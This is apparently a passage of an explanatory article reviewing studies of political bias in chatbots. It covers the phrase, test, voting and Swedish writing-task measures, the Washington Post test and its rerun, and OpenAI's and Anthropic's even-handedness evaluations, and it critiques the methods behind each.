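| Political tests | Three tests, ten times each | Left of centre on average | Close to the centre |

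To compile the list of phrases, Rozado searched congressional speeches for two-word terms that one party uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans, and kept the 1,000 most lopsided terms from each party. GPT-4o-mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the texts about public figures as negative, neutral or positive.

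Chatbots lean in the same political direction on the tests and in the texts they write. The two measures don't quite agree for base models, and Rozado again suspects that incoherent answers hid a slight lean on the tests.

A score of zero on the phrase measure may not be politically neutral. Rozado checked the measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. That shows that it ranks outlets well, but not that zero is neutral. LeftWingGPT used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightWingGPT favoured Republican phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests this may be because Democratic terms such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". If so, a politically neutral writer or chatbot would score as slightly Democratic.

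To combine the four measures, Rozado standardised each one (*z*) and took the average:

combined score = (*z*phrases + *z*policies + *z*tone + *z*tests) / 4

By this measure, all 20 chatbots leaned left. The least biased were Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B and an early version of Grok, and the most biased were two versions of Gemini 1.5.

The average of the test scores and the three text measures can't show whether the tests predict what a model writes. Suppose a model is 1.5 standard deviations to the left of the average model on the tests and 0.5 to the right on each text measure. Its combined score is 0, the same as a model that is average on everything. The correlation between the test scores and the text measures across the 20 chatbots would be more useful, but Rozado doesn't report it.

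### The same models as voters, legislators and justices

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares 43 models with three groups of Americans. Besides the survey questions and Supreme Court cases, the models voted on 1,221 bills as if they were members of the House of Representatives. The researchers placed them on a chart with 1,327 real legislators, using a method that puts people who vote alike close together.

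On the main party dimension, the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. But on the voters' survey, every model was on the Democratic side, and GPT-4o and several others were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three least liberal, was only slightly more conservative than the average weak Democrat.

The order of the models also differed between tests. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills, among those nearest the centre on the court cases, and among the most liberal on the survey. Phi 3.5 MoE was at the liberal end on the bills and the conservative end on the survey. The survey answers would therefore have predicted the wrong order for these two models' votes on the congressional bills. However, the bills and the survey cover different subjects, and a model's tendency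 to answer yes or no could also affect its votes.

These results may depend only partly on telling each model to pretend to be a voter. When the researchers dropped that instruction, the survey answers still agreed well with the originals, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 for the 33 models that answered enough questions.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. To measure this kind of inconsistency, the researchers coded each of the 46 survey answers as −1 (liberal) or +1 (conservative) and calculated the variance. If *p* is the share of conservative answers,

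variance = 4*p*(1 − *p*).

The average model had a variance of 0.60, which corresponds to going against its usual side on 8 or 9 of the 46 questions. The median voter's variance of 0.79 corresponds to 12 or 13 questions. When a user asks a model about one of these exceptions, the model's overall score doesn't predict the answer.

The same team also tested whether talking with a model moves people towards its position. Voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its measured position on average. But the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without such instructions, the researchers found no persuasive effect despite the models' left-wing survey scores, and their margin of error excluded even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

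### Writing about the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the largest recent study of political writing by AI models, gave them writing tasks instead of a questionnaire. A team led from Chalmers University of Technology took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting guides and added ten of its own. The team combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption, and used three versions of each prompt (neutral, in favour and against). Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish in July and August 2026.

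Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the six, rated each text from fully in favour to fully against. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from +2 to −2 and averaged them to get each model's position on each issue. They compared the positions from neutral prompts with those of the eight parties in parliament, whose positions the voting guides had coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions over the 97 issues.

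| Party, from left to right | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had distances within 0.04 of Claude's. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. No difference between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), describes all the models except Grok as usually in the middle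 of Swedish politics.

The "in the middle" result partly reflects how the distance is calculated. A balanced text scores 0, but no party can have a position of 0, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be closest to the party that gave the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. GPT was close to this case because it wrote mostly balanced texts.

With GPT's distances as a rough baseline, Claude is 0.04 to 0.07 closer to the three parties on the left and 0.04 to 0.07 further from the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats. DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral show the same pattern. Grok is 0.14 further from the Left Party and 0.11 closer to the Sweden Democrats. These gaps are tiny on a four-point scale, but they suggest that the first four models lean slightly to the left of GPT and that Grok leans slightly to the right of it.

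The models also tended to support whatever proposal they were writing about. Apart from Grok, they averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92 respectively, which is a consistent conservative position. The prompts may explain the general tendency, because the paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Writing tasks can thus have the same problem as questionnaires whose statements all invite agreement.

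Grok's result is consistent with its test scores, since it was also the least left-wing model in several questionnaire studies. But those studies tested other versions of Grok, mostly in English, and measured political leaning against a different centre.

### Thirty words for the *Washington Post*

The *Washington Post* reported a much more dramatic result in June 2026 in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. It asked several chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43 per cent of the time and presented both sides 57 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning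 answers than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab promotes as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so the figure of 43 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 points. A bigger objection is that the prompt told the models to write no more than 30 words in ninth-grade language and called the answer an essay. Thirty words leave little room for a second point of view, and essays often argue for a single view.

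A critic reran the test without some or all of these instructions, and both models gave fewer purely left-leaning answers. GPT-5.5's share fell to 62 per cent without the word limit and to 34 per cent without any of the style instructions. Claude's share fell from 38 per cent with the original prompt to 17 per cent without the word limit and 9 per cent without any of the style instructions.

Some questions also had a "right-wing" answer that few conservatives would give. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. When the critic kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of each party's supporters took the expected side, GPT-5.5's share dropped to 16 per cent and Claude's to zero.

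However, a model can present both sides and still favour one, for example by mentioning a conservative argument and then explaining why it is wrong. On a stricter rating in the same rerun, 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers to those questions favoured the left at least a little, compared with 30 per cent of Claude's. The *Post* therefore seems to have exaggerated how one-sided the models are, but it was probably right that they lean left.

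### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

Both companies now evaluate their models on written answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover little of what people use a chatbot for, and miss bias that appears in longer answers. Its evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

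- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones.

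The overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it can't confirm or refute a left-wing result on the Compass. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1 per cent of political answers.

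Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. The main score is the share of pairs in which the model helps both sides equally well, because Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. A questionnaire can't measure this, since it records which side a model picks and not how well it would argue for the other.

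The evaluation has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their usual background instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so the comparison was not entirely equal. Anthropic notes that such instructions can noticeably affect the result.

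In the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most libertarian model on the Compass, and Grok 4 was the only one that differed from the rest on economics. Their even-handedness scores, from a separate study, differ by only one point. The two studies used different settings, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that models with quite different questionnaire results can be about equally willing to help both sides.

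Anthropic has since reported higher scores, giving 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and 99 per cent for the three Claude 5.5 models in October. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, describes a small outside check on two of the three. A judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on between 34 and 36 of the 36 prompt pairs. A result of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 per cent, so the check supports a high score but can't distinguish 95 per cent from 99.

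### Task, country or coder

In American material, test scores and written answers mostly lean the same way, to the left. The exceptions have identifiable causes, and the main one is often the task the model is given. In the rerun of the *Post*'s test, the changed prompt can explain the large drop in one-sided answers, but the coding can't, because an AI judge agreed with 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels. Röttger and colleagues had likewise seen older models change sides when they wrote freely instead of picking an answer.

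Results also differ by country. An American study using similar writing tasks found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, whereas in Sweden most models landed near the middle. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* suggests that Swedish politics is further left, for example on taxes and welfare, so similar texts end up nearer the centre. This is plausible, but the two studies also covered different issues, and part of the Swedish result comes from how balanced texts were scored.

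It is harder to tell how much the choice of rater affects the results, because nearly all these studies use one language model to rate another. The Swedish team has prepared 540 texts for two people to check, but the checking is not finished. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human raters in a similar exercise. Agreement between models doesn't prove that their ratings are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

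The graders can also apply the same definition differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors asked users to judge the political slant of models' answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. Users' own politics influence their judgements, but they are also the people the slant would affect.
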